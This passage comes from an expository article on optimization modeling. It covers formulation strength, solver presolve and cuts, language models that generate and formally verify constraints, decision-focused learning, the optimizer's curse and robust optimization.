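The smallest $M$ that works is 10. But the relaxation allows $z$ to be ½, and then each constraint has five hours of slack and both jobs can start at time 0. If the goal is to minimize the sum of the start times, the relaxation gives 0, while the true answer is 3.

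A convex-hull formulation has separate copies of the start times for each order, so that $s_1 = s_1' + s_1''$ and $s_2 = s_2' + s_2''$:

$$s_2' \ge s_1' + 3z, \qquad 0 \le s_1', s_2' \le 7z,$$

$$s_1'' \ge s_2'' + 3(1-z), \qquad 0 \le s_1'', s_2'' \le 7(1-z).$$

If $z$ is 1, the double-primed copies are 0 and the others put job 1 first. If $z$ is ½, each order still contributes half of its three-hour delay. The sum of the start times is at least $3z + 3(1-z) = 3$ for every value of $z$, so the relaxation gives the right answer.

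The drawback is size. Twelve jobs that each visit twelve machines have 144 start times but 792 pairs of operations that need the same machine, so four copies per pair would add 3,168 variables. These would also describe the hull only for each pair, not for the whole schedule. An improvement that adds no variables is to keep the big-M form and calculate the smallest safe $M$ for each pair.

Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FormuEvo*, timed scheduling problems of this size with Gurobi. The standard formulation, with one large $M$ throughout, took an average of 17.7 seconds. A version with a separate $M$ for each pair, tighter limits on start times and several other changes took 15.4 seconds. An expert formulation from 2016 that replaced the usual big-M constraints with variables for idle time took 158 seconds. The modest gain from better $M$ values may mean that Gurobi was already tightening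 them.

### Routes without separate loops

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the tour goes directly from city $i$ to city $j$. Requiring one arrival and one departure per city isn't enough, because the solver could then return several separate loops.

In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson ruled out loops through only some of the cities by requiring that any group of $k$ cities, short of all of them, contain at most $k - 1$ legs of the tour. A loop through those $k$ cities would need $k$ legs. A hundred cities have more than $10^{30}$ such groups, so solvers start without these constraints and add the ones that a relaxed solution violates.

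In 1960 Clair Miller, Albert Tucker and Richard Zemlin published a much shorter formulation. It gives each of the $n$ cities except the starting one a position $u_i$ between 2 and $n$ and requires

$$u_i - u_j + 1 \le (n-1)(1 - x_{ij}).$$

If the tour goes from $i$ to $j$, then $j$ must have a later position, which is impossible all the way around a loop that misses the starting city. But this is a big-M constraint with $M = n - 1$, and if all the positions are equal, it only limits $x_{ij}$ to $(n-2)/(n-1)$. With a hundred cities, the relaxation can therefore set both $x_{ij}$ and $x_{ji}$ to 98/99. The 1954 constraints limit their sum to 1, so *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of formulations as its standard example of a difference in strength.

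Yuan and colleagues timed only formulations that can be written out in full before solving, which excluded the 1954 version. They did test a flow formulation from 1978, in which the salesman leaves the first city with $n - 1$ parcels and drops one in each of the other cities. Parcels can travel only along the tour, so cities on a separate loop would get none.

### Identical bins

Symmetry slows solvers down in a different way. Suppose a modeler wants to pack items into as few identical bins as possible and uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair of item and bin. Any packing with ten bins then has $10!$ (about 3.6 million) versions that differ only in how the bins are numbered. After the solver rules out one version by branching, it may find the same packing again under different numbers.

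A modeler can remove many of these copies with extra constraints, such as one that allows bin 2 only if bin 1 is in use. Or the modeler can choose variables that don't number the bins. The "arc-flow" formulation counts how many items of each weight go into bins that already hold a given load. If three items of weight 20 go into bins that already hold a load of 50, the model doesn't record which three bins they are.

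Yuan and colleagues ran 100 instances of each problem on one processor thread, with a limit of ten minutes per run. The averages below count an unfinished run as ten minutes, so they understate the solving times of formulations that often failed to finish.

| Problem | Formulation | Average time (seconds) | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of 100 cities | Positions (1960) | 95 | 62 |
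| | Parcels (1978) | 8.3 | 100 |
| | Tightest known relaxation (2018) | 600 | 0 |
| Packing 200 items | Item and bin (1960) | 352 | 28 |
| | The same, with symmetry-breaking constraints and limits on the objective | 95 | 42 |
| | Arc-flow (1999) | 5.0 | 100 |
| | Arc-flow, compressed (2016) | 1.4 | 100 |
| 300 depot sites with limited capacity, 600 customers | Summed | 87 | 96 |
| | Per-customer | 113 | 95 |

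The formulation with the tightest relaxation isn't always the fastest to solve. The solver couldn't solve anything with the tightest tour formulation, because it has too many variables and constraints to handle. The per-customer depot form was also somewhat slower than the summed form. These depots have limited capacity, unlike A and B, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the earlier example. But it suggests that a textbook improvement can lose its value once solvers make it themselves. Writing out 180,000 extra constraints in advance slows down every relaxation, whereas a solver can add only the few that matter.

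### What solvers repair on their own

Suppose the careless modeler gives a solver the summed depot model with 1,000 instead of 4. Before branching, the solver runs presolve, a set of routines that remove redundant variables and constraints and tighten the rest. Because four shares of at most 1 cannot add up to more than 4, one of these routines, coefficient tightening, replaces the 1,000 with 4. This raises the bound from 40.4 to 140.

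The solver then looks for cutting planes, or cuts, which are constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution does not. A closed depot makes no deliveries, and no share exceeds 1, so $y_{1A} \le x_A$ must hold. The relaxed solution has $y_{1A} = 1$ and $x_A = ½$, so the solver can add this constraint and the matching ones for the other three near deliveries. These four cuts raise the bound to 200, which gives the full benefit of the per-customer form with half of its constraints.

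Other cuts can be derived without knowing a model's structure. In Bixby's toy problem, where two whole numbers could add up to at most ½, rounding that limit down to 0 immediately stops the otherwise endless search. In the late 1950s, Ralph Gomory developed general cuts based on more elaborate rounding.

Solvers handle symmetry by looking for ways to relabel the variables that leave the whole model unchanged, then skipping branches that only repeat others under new labels. This works only if the model is exactly symmetric. If two vans' costs differ by a penny, the solver can no longer treat them as interchangeable, although the search may be just as repetitive.

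According to Bixby, two research teams modified commercial solvers in the 1980s to reformulate problems automatically with cuts and presolve, and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Most users did not get these techniques until the CPLEX release of 1998. That release changed so much at once that users could not tell from it which of the techniques mattered.

In 2007, Robert Bixby and Edward Rothberg tested the effect of each type of cut by switching off one type at a time. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, report that removing Gomory's cuts hurt performance most, although they were the oldest, but give no slowdown factors. Such tests tend to understate the effect of each type because the remaining cuts can partly compensate for the missing one. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which presolve also made a substantial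 difference.

### Language models that propose constraints

A solver's routines apply generic rules to one instance at a time. A human expert can look at the algebra, see that the problem is about warehouses, and derive constraints that help with every instance. Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP*, tried to automate the expert's work. Their system gives a language model the formulation and a description of the problem, and asks it for additional constraints. It keeps a proposal if the code runs, the best known solutions to a few small test instances remain feasible, and the proposal rules out at least one relaxed solution. The system then measures how much each remaining proposal helps Gurobi, and has the language model combine and modify the best proposals over 20 generations.

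The added constraints shrank the average gap between the relaxation and the true optimum from 24.9% to 0.4% for warehouse location with limited capacity. They let Gurobi reach a given accuracy about four times as fast, while constraints from the research literature made it three times as fast. The speed-up was 5.5-fold for a pickup-and-delivery problem and practically zero for network design. To check whether the language model was only reproducing published work, the researchers invented a new problem and removed its name from the prompt. The average speed-up on this problem was 3.3-fold.

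A search takes up to 20 hours and costs about $30 in language model fees. The researchers estimate that a user would have to solve between 238 and 5,276 instances, depending on the problem, before the saved solver time exceeded the search time. A search is reasonable for a firm that solves the same model every hour, but not for a one-off decision about depots.

Yazdani and colleagues also repeated their tests with Gurobi's own cuts switched off. At seven points during each run, they measured the gap between the best solution and the bound. The table shows how much the added constraints reduced this gap on average.

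| Problem | Gurobi's cuts on | Gurobi's cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse location | 53% | 81% |
| Traveling salesman | 25% | 54% |
| Network design | 15% | 3% |
| Pickup and delivery | 57% | 17% |

On the warehouse and tour problems, the added constraints helped more with Gurobi's cuts turned off, which suggests that the cuts already provided part of the same benefit. On the other two problems, they helped more with the cuts on, so the constraints and cuts probably complemented each other. These results show that built-in cuts leave room for improvement on some problems, though they don't measure how much Gurobi slows down without cuts.

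### Are the new formulations really equivalent?

Passing a few tests does not prove that a constraint is safe. Yazdani and colleagues checked their final constraints against hundreds of proven optimal solutions and found that the constraints excluded none of them. But Robbins and colleagues found five invalid cuts in an earlier version of the system, then called EvoCut. One forbids any loop of three cities that includes the starting city. This is correct for problems with four or more cities, but it rules out every tour when there are exactly three.

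The mistake is easy to miss. The tour formulation that Yuan and colleagues present as their system's best has the same flaw, and they tested it only on instances with at least 30 cities. The flaw matters little for tours, because nobody needs a solver for three cities, but a similar oversight in a staffing model might matter on a day when a ward has only one nurse.

In Robbins and colleagues' system, a language model writes both formulations in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, and tries to prove that they are equivalent for every instance. The proof must show how to turn any feasible solution of one formulation into a feasible solution of the other, with better solutions mapping to better ones. On 54 pairs of formulations, Anthropic's Opus 5 proved all 42 valid pairs equivalent and certified none of the 12 invalid ones. Each pair took about seven minutes and cost $1.18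 on average. The usual check, which solves one instance both ways and compares the optimal values, accepted seven of the 12 invalid pairs.

A certificate is reliable only if the Lean versions of the two formulations are accurate. A check for translation errors found none, but the formulations came from academic test sets, and a large industrial model would be harder to check.

### A different choice of variables

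Cuts and presolve mostly work with the variables the modeler chose, which can limit how much they help. In the packing problem, constraints from EvoCut reduced the average time for the item-and-bin formulation from 352 seconds to 29, but 40 of the 100 instances still ran out of time. The arc-flow formulations, which use different variables, solved every instance in a few seconds. The slow formulation in *Right Answers, Costly Models* had the same weakness as the item-and-bin formulation.

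Yuan and colleagues' system can also change the variables. A language model rewrites the whole formulation, then the system runs it and returns the solver's statistics to the language model to identify what is slow. With GPT-5.4-mini, a search cost two or three dollars on the two problems for which they report costs. The system found a tour formulation that took 3.9 seconds, less than half the time of the best expert formulation, and a packing formulation that took 0.8 seconds instead of 1.4. It also cut the time for the capacitated depot problem from 87 seconds to 44.

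These formulations mostly combine known ideas, but choosing and combining such ideas is much of what an expert in formulation does. The tour formulation adds the 1954 constraints, for small groups of cities, to the 1978 parcel formulation, and the packing formulation is another version of arc-flow. The system also did well on two problems with little expert work to draw on, including a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it was 5.5 times as fast as the best alternative.

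Another approach is to train a language model to write formulations that are quick to solve from the start. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded a small language model for formulations that were both correct and quick to solve. On seven problems, its formulations averaged 101 constraints, compared with 117 for a competing model, and solved faster. But the instances had only about 200 variables, which is too few for the speedup to save much time.

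Software therefore handles most of the routine part of this skill. A modeler who writes the summed depot constraint, or an M that is too large, can often still solve the model without much trouble. Until recently, choosing different variables took an expert, but language models can now do some of it for standard problems. Yuan and colleagues leave out methods that split a model into parts and solve them in turn, which experts often need for the largest problems. Someone also has to give the system a correct starting formulation and test instances with known answers.

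None of this requires much knowledge of people. Whether two formulations are equivalent is a mathematical question, and a proof checker can confirm the answer without input from anyone at the company. The main exception is unstated assumptions. A rule such as "every tour has at least four cities" may be obvious to a dispatcher but appear nowhere in the model. In a version of their test without Lean proofs, Robbins and colleagues left out the assumptions that were implicit in the original problem descriptions. Opus 5's accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 96% to 76%.

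Equivalent formulations can also differ in ways the model leaves out. Depots A and B are interchangeable in the model, so a modeler could break the symmetry by allowing B to open only if A does. The lowest cost would still be 200, but this rule would exclude the plan that opens B alone, so a planner who would have preferred B because of the staff's commute would never see it.

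## Estimating the numbers the model needs

Solvers treat every parameter as correct, whether it was looked up or forecast. A delivery company can find its depot rent in the lease, but it has to forecast next week's demand and this afternoon's traffic. Statistical models usually produce these forecasts, though Liu and colleagues also test whether language models can derive or predict parameters from raw data.

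More accurate forecasts generally lead to better plans, but an error does no harm unless it changes the plan. In the depot model, estimating the cost of a far delivery at 20 instead of 40 would still give the right plan, because the best plan changes only when that cost exceeds 60.

### When a better forecast gives a worse plan

Suppose a van can take either of two routes, which will actually cost 10 and 11, and the company can choose between two cost forecasts.

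| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | Cost paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 11 | | | | |
| Close forecast | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0.72 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Wild forecast | 5 | 16 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The close forecast has small errors, but they make the more expensive route look cheaper, so the company pays 11 instead of 10. The wild forecast is off by 5 on each route but adds no cost, because it overstates the difference between the routes without changing which one is cheaper.

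Researchers call this loss the decision regret. It is the true cost of the plan that the forecast leads to, minus the true cost of the best plan. Let $c$ be the list of true costs and $\hat c$ the forecast. For a plan $w$, the total cost $c^\top w$ is each cost times the amount used, added up. If $w^*(c)$ is the plan a solver returns for costs $c$, then

$$\text{regret} = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

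Small errors can do only limited damage. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves that regret is never larger than the size of the forecast error times the size of the difference between the chosen plan and the best one. The close forecast's errors total 1.2, so the regret from picking the wrong route could not have been more than 1.2. But a real plan may depend on thousands of forecasts, and small errors in many of them can add up.

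### Training a forecast for the decision

The usual approach, predict-then-optimize, has two stages. The modeler first collects past cases, each with the costs that occurred and facts known beforehand, such as the weather and the time of day, and fits a prediction model to them, typically by minimizing the average squared error. Then, for each new decision, the model predicts the costs and a solver finds the best plan for those predictions. The solver and the constraints don't affect how the prediction model is fitted.

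This would not matter if the predictions were perfect, since decisions based on a perfect forecast have no regret. Any real prediction model makes errors, and minimizing squared error may put them where they change the decision. Liu's tutorial has an example in which one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on road conditions, measured on a scale from 0 to 8. The better route changes when conditions reach about 1. The straight line that best fits the data predicts that the change happens at 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever conditions are between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much worse but predicts the change at the right point. Collecting more data above 4 would improve the fit without helping the driver, who needs to know what happens around 1.

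Decision-focused learning instead trains the prediction model to minimize regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) use regret to measure error during training in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* and call it the SPO loss, after the title.

Regret is hard to train on because most modern prediction models learn by following a gradient. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's settings would change the loss, then adjusts the settings in the direction that reduces it. If the close forecast moves from (10.6, 10.4) to (10.59, 10.41), the company still takes route 2 and the regret is still 1. It stays at 1 until the two forecasts cross, then drops to 0. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the program no direction in which to adjust the settings. The same happens in any linear program, because the solver's answer stays at one corner until it jumps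 to another.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+. With $S$ for the set of plans that satisfy the constraints, their formula is equivalent to

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = (2\hat c - c)^\top w^*(c) \;-\; \min_{w \in S}\,(2\hat c - c)^\top w.$$

The costs $2\hat c - c$ are the forecast with its errors doubled. The SPO+ loss is how much more the truly best plan costs than the cheapest plan under these exaggerated costs. Doubling the close forecast's errors gives costs of 11.2 for route 1, the truly best plan, and 9.8 for route 2, so the loss is 1.4. Doubling the wild forecast's errors gives 0 and 21, so route 1 is still the cheapest and the loss is 0.

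For these two routes the formula simplifies to

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - 2(\hat c_2 - \hat c_1)\}.$$

The loss falls steadily as the forecast for route 2 rises relative to route 1, so it shows which way to adjust the forecasts during training. It reaches zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true one. A forecast of (10.4, 10.6) picks the right route and has no regret, but its SPO+ loss is 0.6 because the predicted gap of 0.2 is too small. In the simplest case, SPO+ is the same as the hinge loss used in support vector machines, an older method for sorting cases into two classes.

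SPO+ is also never smaller than regret, so a low value guarantees good decisions on the cases it was computed from. To see why, compare the truly best plan with the plan the forecast leads to, under the exaggerated costs:

$$(2\hat c - c)^\top\big(w^*(c) - w^*(\hat c)\big) = 2\,\hat c^\top\big(w^*(c) - w^*(\hat c)\big) + \text{regret}.$$

The first term on the right cannot be negative, because $w^*(\hat c)$ is the cheapest plan under the forecast. SPO+ is at least as large as the left-hand side, so it is at least as large as the regret.

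Elmachtoub and Grigas also proved that minimizing SPO+ gives the true average costs, and therefore the best decisions, when data is unlimited, the prediction model can take any form, and the noise meets certain conditions. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends the guarantee to limited data. But ordinary least squares also finds the true averages under such ideal conditions, so the case for SPO+ depends on how well it performs when the prediction model is wrong.

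### Differentiating through the solver

Regret does have a useful gradient in problems where the best plan shifts gradually as the forecast changes. This is common when costs are curved, for example when each extra unit costs more than the last. The best plan then satisfies a set of equations that balance the objective against the constraints. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, differentiate these equations to find how the plan would move if the forecast changed slightly, and use the result to train the prediction model. For linear programs, other researchers first add a small curved term to the objective to smooth out the jumps in the best plan.

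Donti and colleagues tested their method on more than eight years of data from an electrical grid. The grid's operator must schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours, can change output only gradually from hour to hour, and pays 100 times as much for a shortage as for an excess of the same size. The researchers trained one neural network to forecast accurately and another to keep scheduling costs low. The second network's forecasts were less accurate, but its schedules cost 38.6% less.

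A simpler method, which used ordinary training but gave more weight to past cases where errors had been expensive, got most of this saving on average, though its results varied greatly between runs. The accurate network was also at a disadvantage because it assumed that forecast errors followed a bell curve with the same spread at all times. The researchers knew this was false, and a mistake about the spread is costly when shortages are so expensive. In a second test, on charging and discharging a battery as prices change, the new method did better on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

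### How the methods compare

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on artificial data for finding the cheapest path through a grid of 40 road segments. The main comparison used only linear prediction models. When the true relationship was linear or nearly so, least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. SPO+ generally outperformed least squares as the relationship became more curved. But with 5,000 past cases, random forests, which can fit curves, did about as well as SPO+ on the curved problems. A more flexible prediction model may therefore work as well as SPO+ when there is enough data to fit it.

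The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compared the two-stage method with ten decision-focused methods, including SPO+, on seven problems. Some of the results are below.

| Problem | Decision-focused methods compared with two-stage |
|---|---|
| Cheapest path, linear relationship | Two-stage had the lowest regret, SPO+ was slightly behind and the rest were much worse |
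| Cheapest path, strongly curved relationship | All but one did better |
| Cheapest path across a terrain map, with costs predicted from an image | All the methods tested did better, especially on larger maps |
| Choosing investments with a limit on risk | SPO+ was usually slightly better, but four methods were worse |
| Scheduling machines around electricity prices | Six did best and four did poorly |
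| Choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit | Five or six did better, depending on the limit |

No method was best on every problem, though SPO+ was consistently among the more reliable. On the terrain maps, small errors added up: a larger map has more squares to predict, so the same typical error is more likely to change the route somewhere. When the task was to pair research papers that cite each other, every method's regret exceeded 80% of the best achievable value. Training for the decision cannot help much if the data contain little information about what the decision depends on.

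These are mostly small or artificial problems. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, report a much larger test in Sierra Leone, where the government gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children. The national supply agency distributes them once a quarter. According to its officials, about 42% of what clinics and hospitals requested was not supplied, even though some places had more than they could use.

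The new system forecasts demand for each product at each facility, then solves a linear program to minimize the expected number of units that patients need but can't get. Training gives more weight to facilities that are likely to run short, because an error there is more likely to leave patients without medicine. In 2023 the agency used the system in five districts chosen at random from 16. Chung and colleagues estimate that patients there received 19% more of the allocated products than they would have otherwise. The government then extended the system to the whole country.

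The 19% is for the whole system, which replaced a spreadsheet and a process that first divided supplies among districts. The field test had no group using the same system with ordinary training, so it can't show how much the decision-focused training contributed. Before the test, though, the researchers found that their training method outperformed existing approaches on historical data.

The project also shows why somebody has to know where the numbers come from. Facilities record the medicine they hand out but not the patients they turn away, so a clinic that always runs out would appear to need very little, and a forecast trained only on its records would keep it undersupplied. Chung and colleagues partly corrected for bad records by using census and satellite data to estimate how many people each facility serves, then pulling the forecasts for places with poor data toward those estimates.

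### When ordinary forecasting is better

If the prediction model can represent the true relationship, two-stage training often needs less data than training on regret, because regret leaves out much of the information in each past case. Errors of 0.1 and 5 give the same regret if they lead to the same plan, but they give different squared errors, and training can use that difference to improve the model. Liu's tutorial cites several papers that prove this disadvantage of training on regret. Donti and colleagues observed it on an inventory problem with a linear relationship, where an ordinary linear model did best.

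Decision-focused training is also slow, because it typically solves the optimization problem again for every past case on every pass through the data. In Mandi and colleagues' scheduling problem, four of the methods, including SPO+, took almost 100 times as long per pass as two-stage training, even though the largest instance had only 20 tasks and took a tenth of a second to solve. For a model that takes an hour to solve, this training would be impractical without shortcuts. One method stores earlier solutions and calls the solver only 5% of the time, and its regret was about as low as that of SPO+ on most problems.

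A more basic drawback is that a forecast tuned to one decision may be bad for another. Suppose a third route opens at a known cost of 7. The wild forecast still puts route 1 at 5, so the company takes it and pays 10, a regret of 3. The close forecast puts both old routes above 10, so the company takes the new one and has no regret. Such changes are common in practice. Mandi and colleagues give the example of package delivery, where the addresses change every day. They also say it is an open question how well a model trained on one problem does on a similar one. Training on a mixture of regret and ordinary error, which Donti and colleagues recommend in practice, should reduce this risk.

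Most of these methods also assume that only the costs are uncertain. If the objective is linear and the constraints are known, the average of each uncertain cost is all the solver needs. Uncertain demand is different. Suppose a shop pays 2 for each unit it orders, loses 10 for each sale it misses, and throws away whatever is left over. It should order enough to cover demand with probability

$$\frac{10 - 2}{10} = 80\%,$$

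which is usually more than average demand. A perfect forecast of the average would therefore be the wrong number to give the solver. With several products, there may be no single forecast for each demand that leads to the best order, and the modeler has to estimate how likely the different combinations are. Some newer methods, such as *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026), add protection against the errors that remain.

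### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated. An option can look best because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so picking the best-looking one favors overestimates. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

They use the example of three options that are all worth exactly 0. The estimates $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ have independent errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is then the average of the largest estimate, which we can work out from the differences between the estimates. The difference between any two has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so its average size is

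$$\mathbb E\,|X_i - X_j| = \sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

For any three numbers, the three pairwise distances add up to twice the distance between the largest and the smallest. That distance therefore averages $3/\sqrt\pi$. The errors are symmetric around 0, so the largest estimate is on average as far above 0 as the smallest is below it:

$$\mathbb E\,\max(X_1, X_2, X_3) = \frac{3}{2\sqrt\pi} \approx 0.85.$$

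The chosen option looks 0.85 better than it is, even though each estimate is unbiased. This gap shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the chosen option is then usually the best one. The table gives the figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction for three options with equally spaced true values.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
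|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original article reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1, which made the problem look much smaller.

The same thing happens when a solver minimizes cost. If the forecast costs are right on average and the constraints are known, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)\big] \;\le\; c^\top w^*(c) \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[c^\top w^*(\hat c)\big].$$

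The left side is the average cost the solver reports. It is no higher than the true minimum, because the solver picks the plan with the lowest forecast cost, and the best plan is always available at a forecast cost that is right on average. The right side is what the chosen plan really costs, which can't be lower than the true minimum. A company that compares the solver's reported costs with its bills will therefore tend to find the bills higher, even if its forecasters have done nothing wrong. Smith and Winkler suggest that this disappointment may be one reason decision makers distrust this kind of analysis.

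Their remedy is to adjust each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it, and to adjust noisy estimates more. Suppose projects of a certain kind have true values that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One project has an estimated value of 2, but the standard deviation of its error is 2. Another has an estimated value of 1, with an error of only 0.5. The standard Bayesian formula multiplies each estimate by the variance of the true values divided by that variance plus the variance of the error:

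$$2 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 4} = 0.4, \qquad\qquad 1 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.8.$$

The second project is now the better choice. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". The result depends on the average and spread assumed for the true values. These assumptions have to come from experience with similar projects or from the whole set of estimates.

Decision-focused learning does not remove the curse and can make the reported cost less meaningful. Under the wild forecast, the company picks the right route and expects to pay 5, but the bill is 10. Multiplying every forecast by 100 would leave the plan and its regret unchanged, so training on regret alone does not keep the forecasts at a realistic level. A company that uses such forecasts needs a separate estimate of the plan's cost before setting a budget.

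### Good forecasts for the wrong model

Regret measures a plan against the model's own objective and constraints, so if the objective is wrong, training forecasts for low regret will fit them to the wrong goal. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume the set of allowed plans is "known with certainty", and Mandi and colleagues assume the same throughout their benchmark.

Sierra Leone's supply agency could easily have chosen such a goal, because reducing the number of facilities that run out of medicine sounds sensible. Chung and colleagues point out that the best way to do that is to send nothing to a few of the busiest facilities, which leaves plenty for the others. Decision-focused training would then have concentrated on predicting which facilities to leave without medicine. The researchers noticed this and minimized unmet need instead, which they could not have learned to do from data on past demand.

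These methods can't detect a missing constraint either. The delivery company could forecast the cost of every trip perfectly, have zero regret, and still send a van to customer 3 on an afternoon when the customer refuses deliveries. The training data would show the mistake only if someone had recorded the refusal, or if a planner had corrected the route and the company had kept the correction.

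## Deciding which uncertainties to guard against

Most of the forecast errors described so far made a plan more expensive than necessary, but an error in a constraint can make a plan impossible to carry out. The best plan usually lies at the limit of some constraints, so even a small error in their coefficients can cause the plan to violate them.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied how badly small data errors affect the solutions of 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. They had to guess which numbers were uncertain. According to their *Robust optimization* (2002), they treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equations as exact, and the other coefficients in the inequalities as uncertain. They solved each problem with CPLEX, changed the uncertain coefficients at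 random by about 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines a constraint in the PILOT4 problem that requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, one term adds about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935. If the true coefficients of the subtracted terms are all 0.1% larger than in the model, the sum falls by about 105, or roughly 450% of 23.4. With random coefficient errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated this constraint in half the trials, and in 18% of trials the sum fell short by more than 150% of 23.4.

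These percentages look worse partly because 23.4 is so small compared with the amounts on either side. Whether a shortfall of 105 matters depends on what the constraint represents. We can't learn that from the study, or how accurate the coefficients were. But guarding against all errors of up to 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% on every NETLIB problem.

### Four customers who may order more

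Protection often costs more than that. Suppose depot A serves all four customers, and each usually orders 10 units a week but may order 13. The company needs capacity for 52 units a week to cover high orders from all four customers at once, but only 46 to cover high orders from at most two.

Robust optimization looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraints for every combination of values in an "uncertainty set". In a full model, the company also decides which customers the depot serves. Let $y_i$ be the share of customer $i$'s order that comes from the depot, $C$ the depot's capacity, and $\zeta_i$ the fraction of the possible increase that actually occurs. For an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, the constraint is

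$$\sum_i (10 + 3\zeta_i)\,y_i \le C \quad \text{for every } \zeta \text{ in } \mathcal U.$$

This amounts to infinitely many constraints, so the modeler has to find an equivalent finite version. The table gives three common sets and the capacity each requires to serve all four customers.

| Set | Increases it allows | Finite version | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each $\zeta_i$ between 0 and 1 | $13\sum_i y_i \le C$ | 52 |
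| Ellipsoid | $\sum_i \zeta_i^2 \le \Omega^2$ | $10\sum_i y_i + 3\Omega\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2} \le C$ | 46 if $\Omega = 1$ |
| Budget | Each $\zeta_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\sum_i \zeta_i \le \Gamma$ | Given below | 46 if $\Gamma = 2$ |

For the budgeted set, the modeler adds variables $z$ and $p_i$, none of them negative, and requires

$$10\sum_i y_i + \Gamma z + \sum_i p_i \le C, \qquad z + p_i \ge 3y_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

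To see why this is safe, note that the extra demand satisfies

$$\sum_i 3y_i\zeta_i \;\le\; \sum_i (z + p_i)\,\zeta_i \;\le\; \Gamma z + \sum_i p_i,$$

because the $\zeta_i$ add up to at most $\Gamma$ and none exceeds 1. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the new constraints don't exclude any safe plan. With all four customers served and $\Gamma = 2$, setting $z = 3$ and every $p_i = 0$ gives $40 + 6 = 46$.

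The budgeted version is still linear, while the ellipsoid requires a solver that can handle the square root. But the algebra works equally well for any $\Gamma$ or $\Omega$. The user has to choose the set, both in the theory and in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015). One of the theory's basic assumptions is that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the set. At the depot company, choosing $\Gamma = 2$ therefore means accepting that the plan may fail in a week with three high orders.

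The shape of the uncertainty set can matter as much as its size. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 article describes an antenna made of 40 rings that should pick up signals from some angles and ignore the rest. With no errors in the rings' settings, the ordinary optimal design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018, where 1 is the most it should have in the desired directions. In simulations with errors of up to 0.1% in the settings, this rose to between 97 and 536. A design that guarded against a box-shaped set of errors kept it at 0.11, and one that guarded against an ellipsoid kept it at about 0.065. The ellipsoid did better because it left out cases where all 40 errors are as harmful as possible at once, which is very unlikely if the errors are independent.

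### How much risk is left?

Dimitris Bertsimas, who later worked on Boston's school schedule, and Melvyn Sim published the budgeted set in 2004, together with bounds on the risk it leaves. The simplest version given by Gorissen and colleagues assumes that the deviations are independent, average zero and never exceed their limits. With $n$ uncertain numbers, the probability that the constraint fails is then at most

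$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

Applying this to the depot means assuming that orders vary between 7 and 13, with an average of 10. For four customers and $\Gamma = 2$, which gives a capacity of 46, the bound is 61%, which is almost useless to the company. If each order is equally likely to be 7 or 13, that capacity is too small only when all four are high, which has a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%. For $\Gamma = 4$, the bound is still 14%, although total orders can never exceed the capacity of 52.

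The same formula becomes useful with 400 customers. Protecting against any 61 high orders brings the bound below 1% and requires a capacity of 4,183, compared with 5,200 for full protection. The extra capacity needed for full protection grows in proportion to the number of customers, but the typical deviation in the total grows only with the square root of that number, because high and low orders mostly cancel out in a large group.

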